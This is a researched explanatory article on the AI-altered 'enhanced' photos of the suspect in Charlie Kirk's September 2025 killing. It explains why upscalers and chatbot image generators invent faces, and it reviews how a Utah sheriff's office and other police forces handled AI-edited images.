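# AI-"enhanced" FBI photos of the suspect in Charlie Kirk's killing, September 2025

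## What did the FBI release, and what did people make from it?

A gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and co-founder of the youth organisation Turning Point USA, on 10 September 2025 during an outdoor event at Utah Valley University in Orem, Utah. The next day the FBI published grainy frames from campus security cameras showing a "person of interest", someone police want to identify or question but have not charged. Within hours, people on social media had run these stills through AI tools and were posting the results as "enhanced" photographs. The pictures were sharp and detailed, but the tools had made up the face. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of them. After an arrest, other people compared such pictures with the accused man's booking photo and argued that the FBI had caught the wrong man.

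The accused, Tyler Robinson, was 22 when he surrendered. He has pleaded not guilty, and a court has ordered him to stand trial. The AI tools had only the stills to work from, whoever the person in them turns out to be.

### From the shooting to the arrest

Kirk was taking questions from a crowd when a single shot hit him in the neck. *A timeline of Charlie Kirk’s assassination and the arrest of a suspect*, an Associated Press (AP) chronology published by WHYY, puts the shot at about 12:20 p.m. Utah time. Police took two people into custody that day and released both. FBI director Kash Patel posted at 4:21 p.m. that the "subject" was in custody, then at 5:59 p.m. that the person had been released (Michigan Public, 2025).

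Early on 11 September, Beau Mason, the commissioner of the Utah Department of Public Safety, told reporters that investigators had good video of the person they were looking for but would release it only if they failed to identify the person themselves (The Christian Post, *FBI releases video, new photos of person of interest*, 2025). But within about three hours, the FBI's Salt Lake City office posted two pictures on X (formerly Twitter).

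The FBI's first two pictures came out hours before 7:55 that evening, the only release time in the AP chronology. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Charlie Kirk shooting* (2025), a page of timed updates, puts the first release at 10 a.m. Utah time, and NBC News Clone's *Video shows apparent shooter fleeing rooftop after Charlie Kirk assassination* (2025), a rewritten copy of NBC's live blog, puts it at 9:53. The AP's own *FBI releases photos of person of interest*, by Tucker, Durkin Richer and Bedayn (2025), describes two photos and is time-stamped 12:30 p.m. in Utah. The Utah Department of Public Safety released four more images shortly after 6 p.m. The 7:55 entry matches the news conference where officials showed those four again with a new video, so the AP chronology seems to have combined the two releases. AI-altered pictures were already on X by mid-afternoon, so the chronology's timing would place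 them before the photographs people made them from.

The new video showed a person running across a campus roof, dropping to the grass and walking towards a wooded area where investigators later found a rifle. Patel later said that releasing it went against "law enforcement recommendations", according to Audacy's *FBI director says video of Kirk shooting suspect was released*. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, told the news conference that the public had sent more than 7,000 tips and asked for more.

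By then the search was nearly over. At 8:02 p.m. the sheriff of Washington County, in south-western Utah, took a call from a retired detective, a friend of the Robinson family, who said he knew who the shooter was. According to charging documents, Robinson's mother had recognised him in a picture the authorities released. The AP reports that Robinson surrendered at the sheriff's office at around 9 p.m., but in CBS News' *Charlie Kirk shooting suspect in custody after manhunt*, Patel says custody began at 10 p.m. and Cox puts it in the early hours of 12 September. The public learned of the arrest at 8:05 that morning, according to the AP chronology, and the authorities released the booking photo the same day.

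### What the stills show

The first pictures show a person on a staircase wearing a cap, dark sunglasses, a dark shirt and blue jeans, according to Global News' *Charlie Kirk killing* (2025). The shirt is black and long-sleeved, with an American flag and an eagle across the chest. The cap has a triangle on the front. The Christian Post called the cap blue, but the copy of NBC's blog called it black. The evening batch also showed a backpack and gave a better view of the shoes, which Mason identified as Converse.

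The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) counted six security-camera images released before the arrest, which is consistent with two released in the morning and four in the evening. Only one shows the face from the front, according to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025). The others show the person from behind or from the side. The frontal image is blurry, and the cap and sunglasses hide the eyes and much of the upper face. Anyone who wanted a clear portrait had only that image to work from.

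Officials were asking the public to look at the suspect's clothes more than his face. In the transcript of CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2025), which carried the evening news conference live, Mason repeatedly mentions the "very distinctive" shirt, the triangle on the cap and the shoes, which a relative or a shop assistant might recognise. Donell Harvin, a former homeland security chief for Washington, D.C., said on the same programme that amateur investigators were already posting about where the shirt came from. They could do that from the blurry originals, but not reliably from a version in which the shirt had been redrawn.

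### Two meanings of "enhanced"

Conventional enhancement means cropping a picture, enlarging it, or changing its brightness and contrast. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each of which stores numbers for colour and brightness, and a conventional edit applies a fixed rule to those numbers. For example, software can brighten a picture by adding the same amount to every pixel. Enlarging a picture requires more pixels than the camera recorded, so the software fills the gaps by copying the nearest recorded pixel or blending the ones around it.

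Suppose a face takes up 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 in all. Enlarged four times in each direction, it covers 6,400 pixels, each a copy or a mixture of the original 400. People may find it easier to make out what the camera caught, but the face is still blurry and the edit has added no detail.

An AI upscaler fills the same 6,400 pixels with predicted detail. Its developers train it on large numbers of pictures, from which it learns which sharp details tend to go with which kinds of blur. It then adds those details, such as skin texture, the edge of a lip or stitching on a cap. An image generator draws a whole new picture, guided by the supplied photograph and the user's typed request, so it can change even parts of the original that were clear. Both tools produce what looks like a better photograph without marking which parts came from the camera.

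Mason told the evening news conference that the stills on the screen "have been enhanced" and were "slightly different" from the earlier ones. The AP repeated the word, and Little Apple Post's *FBI releases new video of suspect in Charlie Kirk assassination* (2025) carried the AP's phrase "new and enhanced photos". A reader who had been seeing AI-"enhanced" pictures on X all day could easily have supposed that the police were using AI too.

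The official "enhanced" images were probably not made with AI. Mason did not describe how they were processed, but Denver7 (2025) reported that they came from surveillance video separate from the rooftop footage, and DW's fact-checkers treated all six official images as genuine camera frames when they looked for signs of AI elsewhere. Officials most likely found more frames and then cropped or brightened them, though this is an inference from how the pictures look and where they came from.

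### What users made

The first AI-altered pictures appeared as replies to the FBI's post. Peters (2025) described them in *Internet detectives are misusing AI to find Charlie Kirk’s alleged shooter*, published by the technology site The Verge at 3:26 p.m. Utah time, about five and a half hours after the first release and well before the second. Peters reported that many users had replied "almost immediately" with high-resolution versions of the two stills. Some looked plausible at a glance, but others were plainly off, such as one with a different shirt and the enormous jaw of an internet meme. The users presented the pictures as help for the search, though Peters noted that posting them was also a good way to collect likes and reposts.

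Peters thought that some of the pictures came from Grok, the chatbot built into X, and others from tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot tell which tool made most of the pictures, but some posters named the one they used. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found several X users who wrote that they had asked Grok to enhance the stills, and who got back a picture of a different person. One request for better quality produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Other pictures have a watermark, including the one shared by the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which had Grok's.

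In *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, FOX 13 News in Salt Lake City said it had found its logo in the corner of AI-altered pictures that it had neither made nor distributed. The station said somebody had given an AI tool a copy of an FBI still taken from its coverage, and the tool had carried the logo over into the new picture. The logo could mislead Facebook users into thinking that a picture of an invented man came from a local news station. Other posters said they had used AI but misunderstood what it does. One offered "an AI clean up of the image", as if the tool had only made the original photo clearer.

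On 11 September Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer who is close to the White House, posted three pictures, asked "Does anyone know who this guy is?" and wrote that the FBI was looking for him. Gizmodo (2025) identified one picture as a real still and the other two as AI-altered, but Loomer's post did not distinguish them. This made the alteration harder to detect than in a reply with a single glossy portrait, because a follower who checked the real still against the FBI's page would have found a match and so had some reason to trust the other two. Gizmodo does not say who altered the two pictures or with what tool.

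Someone also made a crisp video of the person of interest, which an X account called @ProjectConstitu posted under the headline "BREAKING: FBI Names PERSON OF INTEREST in Charlie Kirk Assassination!" The FBI had not named anyone; it had published the stills because it did not have a name. The post also described the person as "armed & dangerous", a warning absent from the FBI's appeal, and gave the FBI's real telephone number for tips. Together, these details made the post look much like an official notice.

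Miller (2025), in *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video of Person Sought*, compared the video with the originals for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The person in the video had a rounder face and rounder shoulders. The design on the shirt, the item Mason most wanted people to look at, did not match the one in the security footage. The footsteps on the soundtrack sounded like boots or hard shoes, although the person in the stills appears to be wearing sneakers. The tool had an image of the shirt to work from and got it wrong, but it must have invented the footsteps, because a still photograph has no sound.

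In comments under the post, the account holder soon wrote that "the video is AI but the Pics aren't" and explained how Grok was involved. The account holder still recommended the video as a clearer view of the person, saying that the footage "helps enhance it". The disclosure was in the comments, while the post itself referred to breaking news from the FBI.

An analysis by CBS News of false claims about the killing described what looks like the same video, with smoothed features and a jumbled shirt design. It did not name the account that posted the video, but reported that the account had more than two million followers and that users had reposted the video thousands of times. It also identified an AI-altered still of a man who looked much older than 22, and counted ten posts in which Grok gave the wrong name for the suspect before the authorities had released one. During the same hours,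 people were using Grok to try to get a clearer picture of the person of interest.

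## Why can an AI tool not recover a face from a blurry picture?

Thomas Nowotny, who heads the AI research group at the University of Sussex, told BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, that an AI tool asked to unblur an image is just making a prediction based on the images it was trained on. BBC Verify published a warning about the AI-altered pictures at 12:54 p.m. British time on 12 September, before the public learned of the arrest, when users with millions of followers were already sharing them.

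Developers train such a tool by blurring many sharp photographs and having it learn to predict the sharp versions. They can check every prediction because they still have the originals. Nobody has a sharp original of the FBI still to check the tool's prediction against, and the result can look equally convincing whether it is right or wrong.

### Many faces fit one blur

Blurring or shrinking a picture replaces groups of pixels with their average. For example, four neighbouring pixels might each have a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A flat grey patch of 100, 100, 100, 100 and a striped patch of 40, 160, 40, 160 both average 100. A camera that records only the average stores the same number for both, and no later calculation can recover the original patch from that number. About 8.75 million combinations of four whole-number values average exactly 100.

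An upscaler that enlarges a picture four times in each direction has to produce 16 pixels for every one it receives. Most combinations of pixels that average to the recorded values would look like static. The tool can rule those out because it has learned from training that faces have two eyes, a nose and a mouth, but many possible faces remain. If thin lips and full lips average to the same few pixels, the picture does not determine which the person had. Where sunglasses cover the eyes, the tool has no average of the eyes to work from.

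### Why the answer looks sharp

Developers often score an upscaler by taking the difference between each predicted pixel and the true one, squaring it and averaging the results. Suppose the four pixels are equally likely to be 40, 160, 40, 160 or 160, 40, 160, 40. If the upscaler predicts a flat grey of 100 for every pixel, it is always off by 60, so its squared error is 3,600. If it picks one of the striped patterns, it is exactly right half the time and off by 120 the other half, so its squared error averages 7,200. The flat grey gets the better score even though it is certain to be wrong.

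*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result that, when a network is scored by squared error, its best possible output is a weighted average of all the realistic pictures that would shrink to the one supplied. An average of many faces is blurry, and a better-designed network scored the same way would not fix that.

A generative upscaler avoids the blur by picking one plausible picture instead of averaging the possibilities. But *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung, notes that blur at least shows where a tool is uncertain. A generative upscaler can return pictures that are "sharp and detailed, yet completely incorrect", including some that show a different person's face.

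### A white Barack Obama

PULSE, a tool built by Menon and colleagues at Duke University, generates a new face instead of sharpening the blurry picture. It starts with a random face from StyleGAN, an image generator trained on high-quality photographs of faces. It shrinks that face, compares the result with the blurry picture, adjusts the face and tries again, taking 100 steps in about five seconds. It can turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, which has 4,096 pixels for each original one. Different starting faces lead to different results, and the paper shows several visibly different people whose faces all shrink to the same blurry picture.

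In a test with smaller enlargements, 40 raters gave PULSE's pictures an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. The raters did not judge whether the pictures showed the right person.

In 2020 a Twitter post showed that an online version of PULSE had turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Obama was still recognisable in the pixels, as VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* noted. PULSE only looks for a realistic face that roughly matches the pixelated picture when shrunk, and a white man's face can do that. The early public code also had a fault that made it return a face even when the search had failed, so the face it returned for Obama may not have matched even roughly.

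Menon and colleagues looked into why the tool favoured white faces. Neither changing the range of the search nor restarting it from many random points made an apparent difference. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, since another group had found that 72.6% of the people in its pictures were white.

### Tests on restored faces

Researchers can use facial recognition software to measure how much of a person's identity survives restoration. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built line-ups that each contained the right person and five close lookalikes. The recognition program ArcFace picked the right person in 89.5% of them. After the researchers used AI to turn every face in the line-ups towards the camera and sharpen it, accuracy fell to 77.8%. Accuracy rose to 92.8% when they edited only the line-ups that another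 program predicted ArcFace would get wrong.

Some results are much more favourable. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that AI enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, but the test used good photographs that had been artificially degraded, and the paper calls for tests on authentic forensic images. Enhancement can plausibly help with artificially degraded photographs because recognition software works badly on poor pictures, and a cleaned-up version may let it use information that is still there. A real security camera may never have recorded that information. Researchers have also had little real footage to test on, because existing face-quality datasets lack faces from real surveillance cameras, according to *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

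NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance for facial examiners on the US standards agency's website, describes a real search of a face database with a security-camera picture. The original picture brought up the right person's booking photo, though with a low score. After AI sharpening, the search no longer returned that person. The sharpened picture had a different mouth shape and new detail and colour around the eyes.

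Newer restoration methods have the same limit. *HDRFace* (2026) reports an improvement on earlier methods, but it also reports failures, including shifted eye shapes and invented detail in hair, teeth and earrings. It states that "no representation can uniquely recover details that are completely absent" from the picture.

*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) measures invented detail in upscaled pictures. It uses an AI model that takes in both pictures and text to check, by question and answer, whether an upscaled picture shows the same things as the true one. The scores agree well with human judgements. But the method needs the true sharp picture, so it could not have shown whether a particular AI-altered picture of the person of interest was accurate.

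More pictures of the same person help. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines several low-quality images, such as consecutive video frames, because one frame may contain detail that another lacks. Investigators with the full video therefore had more information than people on X, who had a single frontal still.

*IConFace* (2026) used other photographs of the person as a reference and preserved 160 of 167 distinctive features such as moles. But anyone who has reference photographs already knows or suspects who the person is, and a wrong suspicion can affect the result. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) tested this by supplying a photograph of the wrong person. When the blurry picture was almost unrecognisable, the wrong person's photograph dominated the restored face.

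### Chatbots can redraw the whole picture

A dedicated upscaler usually keeps a picture's layout, so its errors tend to be local. Gizmodo recalled two examples. Earlier in September 2025, an upscaler gave Donald Trump a large lump on the forehead, which people took for a serious medical condition. In 2022, upscaled screenshots of Will Smith slapping Chris Rock at the Academy Awards seemed to show a pad on Rock's face, and people claimed the two had planned the slap.

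Grok and ChatGPT contain image generators, which work differently. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora, a generator the company added to Grok. xAI trained it on billions of examples from the internet to predict the next "token", a small unit of text or image data. Aurora builds a picture by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next, given the request, any supplied photograph and what it has already drawn. It can "take inspiration from or directly edit" a user's picture. xAI has since released newer models, so Aurora may not be the version that people used on the FBI stills.

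OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) likewise says that ChatGPT can transform an uploaded picture or use it as "visual inspiration". The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI acknowledged at the time that editing one part of a picture could alter others. OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* (2025) then introduced a setting for developers that better preserves faces and logos, but a faithful copy of a blurry face is still blurry. Unwanted changes also remain a problem. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, written for a newer generator, tells developers to check whether identity is preserved and whether anything has changed that should not have.

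In *A Preliminary Study for GPT-4o on Image Restoration*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked the model behind ChatGPT's image generator to clean up photographs spoiled by rain, haze, blur and other problems. The results were attractive, but one was missing a roadside tree and another was missing part of a swing set at the edge. One cleaned-up picture had about seven times the squared error of the spoiled version. This measure penalises even a slight shift in framing, so the picture did not necessarily look worse, but the tool had clearly done more than remove the rain or haze.

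AI editors are worse at precise edits than at open-ended ones. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* draws on 83,000 requests that Reddit users made to volunteer and freelance photo editors. Human raters judged that the best AI editors could fulfil only about a third of these requests. The AI editors often failed to preserve people's identity and made touch-ups nobody had requested.

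*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) measured how well chatbots fill in a hidden face. Cooper and Farid gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the top halves of 400 sharp portraits, gave Grok 80 of them, and asked for the full faces. They then used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to compare each result with the real face, scoring a perfect match as 1. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people averaged 0.04. Gemini's faces averaged 0.52, Grok's 0.51 and ChatGPT's 0.34. The tools captured some of the likeness, but they had a sharp view of each person's eyes, which the FBI's image does not provide.

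The researchers also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove face masks from photographs of 91 US senators. ArcFace, set to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people, failed to match about half of the edited photographs to the senators' own portraits. When ChatGPT removed the mask from one senator's photograph 100 times, ArcFace's scores for the results ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Anyone who asked for an "enhanced" FBI still and posted the first result was therefore showing one of many faces the tool could have produced.

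Cooper and Farid describe the features in the widely circulated picture from the Kirk case as "almost entirely hallucinated". They did not test that picture, but the tool that made it started from a much poorer image than the ones in their experiments.

### The errors in the altered stills

Fact-checkers found some of the errors in the face, where the still has little detail. Atkinson (2025), in *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods*, reported for the Australian news agency AAP that AI had smoothed the person's features and changed the shape of the nose and lips. BBC Verify found other versions in which the person had gained a moustache.

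The tools also changed things that were easier to see in the stills. The person of interest seems to have white laces in black shoes, but FOX 13 News found a picture in which the laces were black. In a picture PolitiFact examined, Grok had replaced the flag and eagle on the shirt with a white patch of random shapes and distorted the sunglasses. The picture the sheriff's office shared added a watch to the left wrist. According to DW, it also had a person in black trousers in the background, while the FBI still shows someone in a light-coloured shirt coming down the stairs in front of the person of interest. Lost detail may explain some of the damage to the flag, but it does not explain a new bystander, which is the kind of error an image generator would produce if it had redrawn the scene.

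DW found these differences by comparing the picture with the FBI still. It also noted a different eye level, waxy skin, a meaningless symbol on the cap, and that the FBI had never released the picture. A comparison like this is good evidence that someone has altered a picture, because anyone can check whether the original shows a watch. It is much less useful for judging the face, because a tool could copy the shirt, cap and stairs perfectly and still invent the nose, and the original is too blurry to show the mistake.

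DW's team then used ChatGPT to make its own version, which was sharper and more detailed than the original. This showed how easily anyone could make such a picture. The version already in circulation had Grok's watermark.

### Biased training or missing information?

PolitiFact asked Krystyna Sikora, a research analyst at the German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy, why Grok had struggled with the stills. Sikora said that AI models "repeat patterns and biases" from their training material. A model trained on low-quality or distorted images will produce similar results, according to PolitiFact. Sikora said the signs include over-smoothing, lost texture and unnaturally strong lighting.

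Poor training images could explain the waxy skin, but they are probably not the main reason the face was wrong. StyleGAN learned from high-quality photographs, and PULSE, which uses it, still turned a picture of Obama into one of a white man. Even perfect training images would not show whether an average of 100 came from a grey patch or a striped one. Cooper and Farid similarly argue that more powerful models will not remove the main obstacle, which is the nature of the problem.

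Bias does help determine which wrong face a tool produces. When a blurry picture fits several faces, the tool is more likely to produce a kind that was common in its training data, which for StyleGAN meant white faces. This could also explain why one request to Grok produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, since a president appears in many photographs online. Cooper and Farid suggest that chatbots' reconstructions of public figures may depend on how often those people appear in the training data. But nobody seems to have tested this explanation for the Maduro picture, and the resemblance may have been a coincidence.

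### When upscaling is harmless

Nowotny told BBC Verify that AI enhancement is "the perfect tool" for holiday snaps that people want to make crisper and more colourful and that don't have to reflect reality. *Hallucination Score* similarly treats invented texture as acceptable if a viewer would not notice anything out of place, but not incorrect facial features or distorted text. Extra blades of grass in a landscape will rarely mislead anyone. A tool may well get a face wrong in a family photograph, but relatives know what the person looks like and can throw the picture away.

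Investigators may still have some limited use for these tools. According to NIST's guidance, searching a face database with an AI-sharpened picture may bring up the right person, but it may also bring up the wrong one, so the guidance advises "extreme caution". Examiners must then compare any candidate with the original picture, not the sharpened one.

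## What did the sheriff's office do, and should police leave such a picture online?

On 11 September 2025, the FBI asked the public to help identify the person of interest. The same day, the Washington County Sheriff's Office posted an AI-altered picture on Facebook. The caption called it a "much clearer image of the suspect" than others the office had seen in the media. The picture still had Grok's watermark. Facebook users shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News.

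The caption suggests that the office had been following the pictures in the media like everyone else and had nothing better from the FBI. Its followers could easily have assumed that it did, since a sheriff's office might well have access to evidence that the public does not.

The office later edited the post to say that the image "appears to be an AI enhanced photo". The note warned that AI could have distorted the glasses and the design on the shirt and made the skin look waxy and too smooth. This was accurate, but it left out the main problem, that the tool had made up the face. A reader could still have believed that the nose and jaw were right and only surface details were wrong.

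A commenter asked why the post was still up now that the office knew about the AI. The office replied, "We do not delete post," and said deletion was "highly discouraged" for a government agency. The commenter responded sarcastically that researching sources before posting must be discouraged too. FOX 13 News reported the refusal while police were still searching for the gunman.

The sheriff's office shared a still image, not the AI-made video that was also circulating. PolitiFact and FOX 13 News both describe a still, and CBS News attributes the video to an X user.

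### Did Utah's record-keeping rules prevent deletion?

The office's reason had some basis in Utah law, which defines a government record as including any photograph that an agency has "prepared, owned, received, or retained", as quoted in CivicPlus' *Public Records Laws and Social Media Retention in Utah*. The picture would therefore count even if the office had copied it from a stranger on X. Another part of the code, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 63G-2-604. Retention and disposition of records*, requires agencies to keep and destroy records according to set schedules. If the office had deleted the post without saving a copy, it might have broken that rule.

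The state's advice also sounds a little like the office's reply. Utah State Archives' *Social Media Use Guideline for Government Agencies* (2024) warns that deleting content from a platform "may not be a good idea (or even possible)".

But the guideline does not require a record to stay on public view. Only the "record copy", the one an agency treats as the official version, has to follow the schedule, and an agency with two copies can choose which one that is. Once members of the public have commented, the post and comments together become a unique record, so the office would have needed to save the comments, including the argument about deletion, along with the picture and caption. The guideline suggests methods such as a platform's export tools or web-capture software, and says the saved version should include details like the author and date.

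How long the office had to keep that copy depends on what kind of record the post was. Under the guideline, a post that works like a press release is a public relations record. According to the retention table in Utah State Archives' *time to pac up* (2026), agencies keep such records until they no longer need them, then transfer them to the archives. Agencies can destroy "transitory correspondence", such as a notice that an office will be closed, once the matter is over, and neither rule requires them to keep a copy on Facebook.

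The office could therefore have met the state's guidance by archiving a copy of the post with its comments, and then taken the post down. Some local governments may keep their own retention schedules, so a stricter county rule is possible, but the office did not cite one in its reply to the commenter. The office had also already edited the post, which changes a public record too, so it had reason to save the original version even if it didn't plan to delete the post.

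The sheriff's office could have replaced the picture with a notice that explained the error and showed the real FBI still. That would have addressed the better arguments for leaving the post up: deleting a mistake can look like hiding it, and people who saw the picture on the sheriff's page might return there and find the correction.

### Utah's law on police use of AI

Utah's law on generative AI in policing took effect on 7 May 2025, four months before the post. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every police agency to have a policy on its employees' use of such tools. If someone uses generative AI to create all or part of a "written police report or other law enforcement record", the record must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy.

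The law probably did not cover the sheriff's post. It does not define "law enforcement record" or mention social media, and when the bill was before the state senate, Utah News Dispatch's *Utah lawmaker wants police to disclose when they use artificial intelligence* (2025) described it as a measure about police reports. On a broad reading, the picture needed a disclaimer as soon as the office posted it. But the law seems to have been written for officers who use AI themselves, and a policy listing which tools employees may use does little about an employee who shares an AI-altered picture found online.

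The bill's sponsor, Senator Stephanie Pitcher, later proposed changes. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish their AI policies, but it did not address pictures that police get from other people.

### Is an AI-altered picture like a police sketch?

Jim Bueermann, president of the Future Policing Institute and a former Redlands police chief, told FOX 13 News that the sheriff's office "probably" had an obligation to delete the picture. He argued that the picture hampered the investigation, whatever the office intended, because it led people to look at somebody other than the suspect.

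A disclaimer only partly meets that objection. It is lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, and even people who read it have still seen the wrong face. Deletion has limits too, since the sheriff's office had no power to remove the several posts on X where DW found the same picture. The office could still withdraw its own endorsement, which had made the picture look official.

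Bueermann rejected the comparison between Grok's picture and a police sketch, and there are good reasons to agree with him. Police have long published sketches that are only roughly accurate, but a sketch is based on the memory of someone who saw the suspect and can correct the artist. Nobody who had seen the person of interest appears to have checked Grok's picture. It also looked like a photograph, without the visible roughness of a pencil drawing. And police usually turn to a sketch when they have no usable photograph. The FBI had already published real ones, and the invented face competed with them for attention.

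Police in Goodyear, Arizona, interview a witness, make a basic sketch and then use ChatGPT to turn it into a lifelike portrait, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects*. The witness stays in the room and asks for changes. Mike Bonasera, the officer responsible, first used the method on a real case in April 2025, after an attempted kidnapping, with approval from the department's leaders and the county attorney's office. He used it again after a shooting that November. The second portrait shows a man in a hoodie and beanie with a surprised expression, which the witness had mentioned repeatedly. The police published it with a notice that AI had generated it from witness statements and that it "does not depict a real person".

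This avoids two of the problems with the Utah picture, because a witness guides the portrait and the public knows from the start what it is. But ChatGPT has to supply details the witness never described. An artist can leave the skin blank or the jaw vague in a pencil sketch, but a photorealistic portrait has to show both, and viewers cannot tell which features came from the witness.

Little evidence yet shows that the method works. Bonasera tried it on old sketches and thought the results looked strikingly like the suspects police had later identified, but he could already see those suspects' faces when he made the comparison. He also says that the April portrait brought a surge of tips, and that most people now ignore pencil drawings. More tips show that people noticed the portrait, but they don't show that it looked like the right man. Neither portrait had led to an arrest by December 2025.

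### What other police forces did

About two months before Kirk's death, a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, used ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of seized drugs, but the tool altered the whole picture, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). The words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" became gibberish, some packages shrank and other pieces of evidence disappeared, Bangor Daily News reported.

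When Facebook users complained, the department at first denied that the picture was AI-generated. According to Police1, its leaders had assumed that the drug packaging really had nonsense printed on it, and they found the mistake only when the officer showed them the original photograph. The department then took down the post and apologized. It blamed a photo-editing app without mentioning AI, but Police1 reports that it later acknowledged using ChatGPT.

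Westbrook's response shows that police can delete a picture without hiding the mistake. The department provided both versions of the photograph, and the Bangor Daily News ran them side by side. The police chief, Sean Lally, said the department would stop posting evidence pictures and update its social media policy, which it wrote before AI tools were common.

Police in League City, Texas, used a design platform with AI features to make a blurry booking photo of a woman accused of organised retail theft clearer, then published the altered picture in a press release and on social media. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that the department had no formal AI policy and said it would review its practices.

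The police said they had not meant to change the woman's appearance, but AI enhancement fills in missing facial details with guesses, whatever the user intends. They also needed AI less than the people working from the FBI stills, who could not photograph the person of interest again. The department's other promise, to make sure officers take clear booking photos, deals with the problem more directly than any rule about software.

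Police in Auckland, New Zealand, made a similar mistake despite a written AI policy. In September 2026 they posted a photograph of an officer and three music-shop workers with a recovered bass guitar, captioned as a Fender worth $4,299. Commenters pointed out that the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based mainly on reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ, says a staff member had used AI to sharpen the picture and the tool had put the wrong logo on a real Fender.

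Under New Zealand police policy, staff should label AI-generated material and name the tool unless they have an operational reason not to. The post evidently had no label, and the police deleted it after RNZ sent them questions. They said using AI on the photo "goes against police processes". Guitar enthusiasts could catch the error because the caption named the brand, but people asked to identify a stranger have nothing comparable to check the face against.

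The closest parallel to the Utah post is from Martin County, North Carolina, where the sheriff's office posted an AI-altered picture while trying to identify people after a break-in at a motor speedway. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reported that the office took the picture down and the sheriff ended the use of AI to enhance suspect photos. North Carolina has its own records laws, so this example does not establish what a Utah office could do. But Utah's guidance did not rule out the same response, and the reasons for removing the picture were at least as strong during a search for a killer.

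### Zooms and circles in court

Edited images came up again in July 2026 at the accused's preliminary hearing in Provo, where prosecutors had to show they had enough evidence for a trial. They had compiled campus surveillance video that zoomed in on one person and circled him in red. Both are conventional edits that do not invent a face, and neither local report of the video mentions AI.

The defence still objected that the edits could bias viewers. A circle draws attention to one person, and it can also suggest that the same person appears in every clip, which in this case is for the court to decide. The footage shows someone in a dark red T-shirt and shorts in the morning and someone in a dark long-sleeved shirt and trousers shortly before noon. The lead investigator, David Hull, testified that both were Robinson, citing the same shoes among other things.

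KUER's *Investigator details surveillance of Tyler Robinson* says that the defence won its argument on the first day of the hearing and that prosecutors returned on the second with unaltered footage, which Judge Tony Graf allowed the public to see. East Idaho News' *Tyler Robinson preliminary hearing ends — for now — will resume in September* (2026), a report from the Utah broadcaster KSL, says that prosecutors had submitted the edited video as evidence but that only Graf and the lawyers had watched it. On Friday 10 July, the last day of that week's hearing, Graf let Kirk's widow and parents see the edited video too.

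The two accounts are consistent if the objection limited the courtroom's public screen to the unaltered video but Judge Graf could still view both versions. KSL called the edited video "enhanced", the same word people on X had used for Grok's invented faces.

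## Did the altered pictures mislead people or hinder the search?

The AI-altered pictures misled people about the arrest, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they slowed the search. During the search, Jim Bueermann, the former police chief who thought the sheriff's office should delete its picture, told FOX 13 News that the pictures would bring the FBI false information and waste its resources. He also worried that people who suspected the right person might not call if that person looked nothing like an AI-altered picture that had been shared more than the real one.

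### How the search ended

According to the charging document, the Utah County Attorney's Office's *Information* (2025), the accused's mother saw a photo of the suspected shooter in the news on 11 September and thought it looked like her son. She called him, and he said he was at home sick and had been there the day before too. Her husband agreed that the photo looked like their son. He also believed the suspected murder weapon matched a rifle his son had received as a gift, so he asked him for a photo of the rifle but got no reply. The parents persuaded their son to meet them at their home, where a family friend, a retired deputy sheriff, helped convince him to surrender. These are prosecutors' allegations.

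The suspect surrendered that night at the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which had posted its AI-altered picture the same day. Sheriff Nate Brooksby said that the friend drove the family in and that they waited about two and a half hours for investigators, according to WRTV's *Utah sheriff details shock, rumors in arrest of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The wait may partly explain why officials gave such different times for when he was taken into custody.

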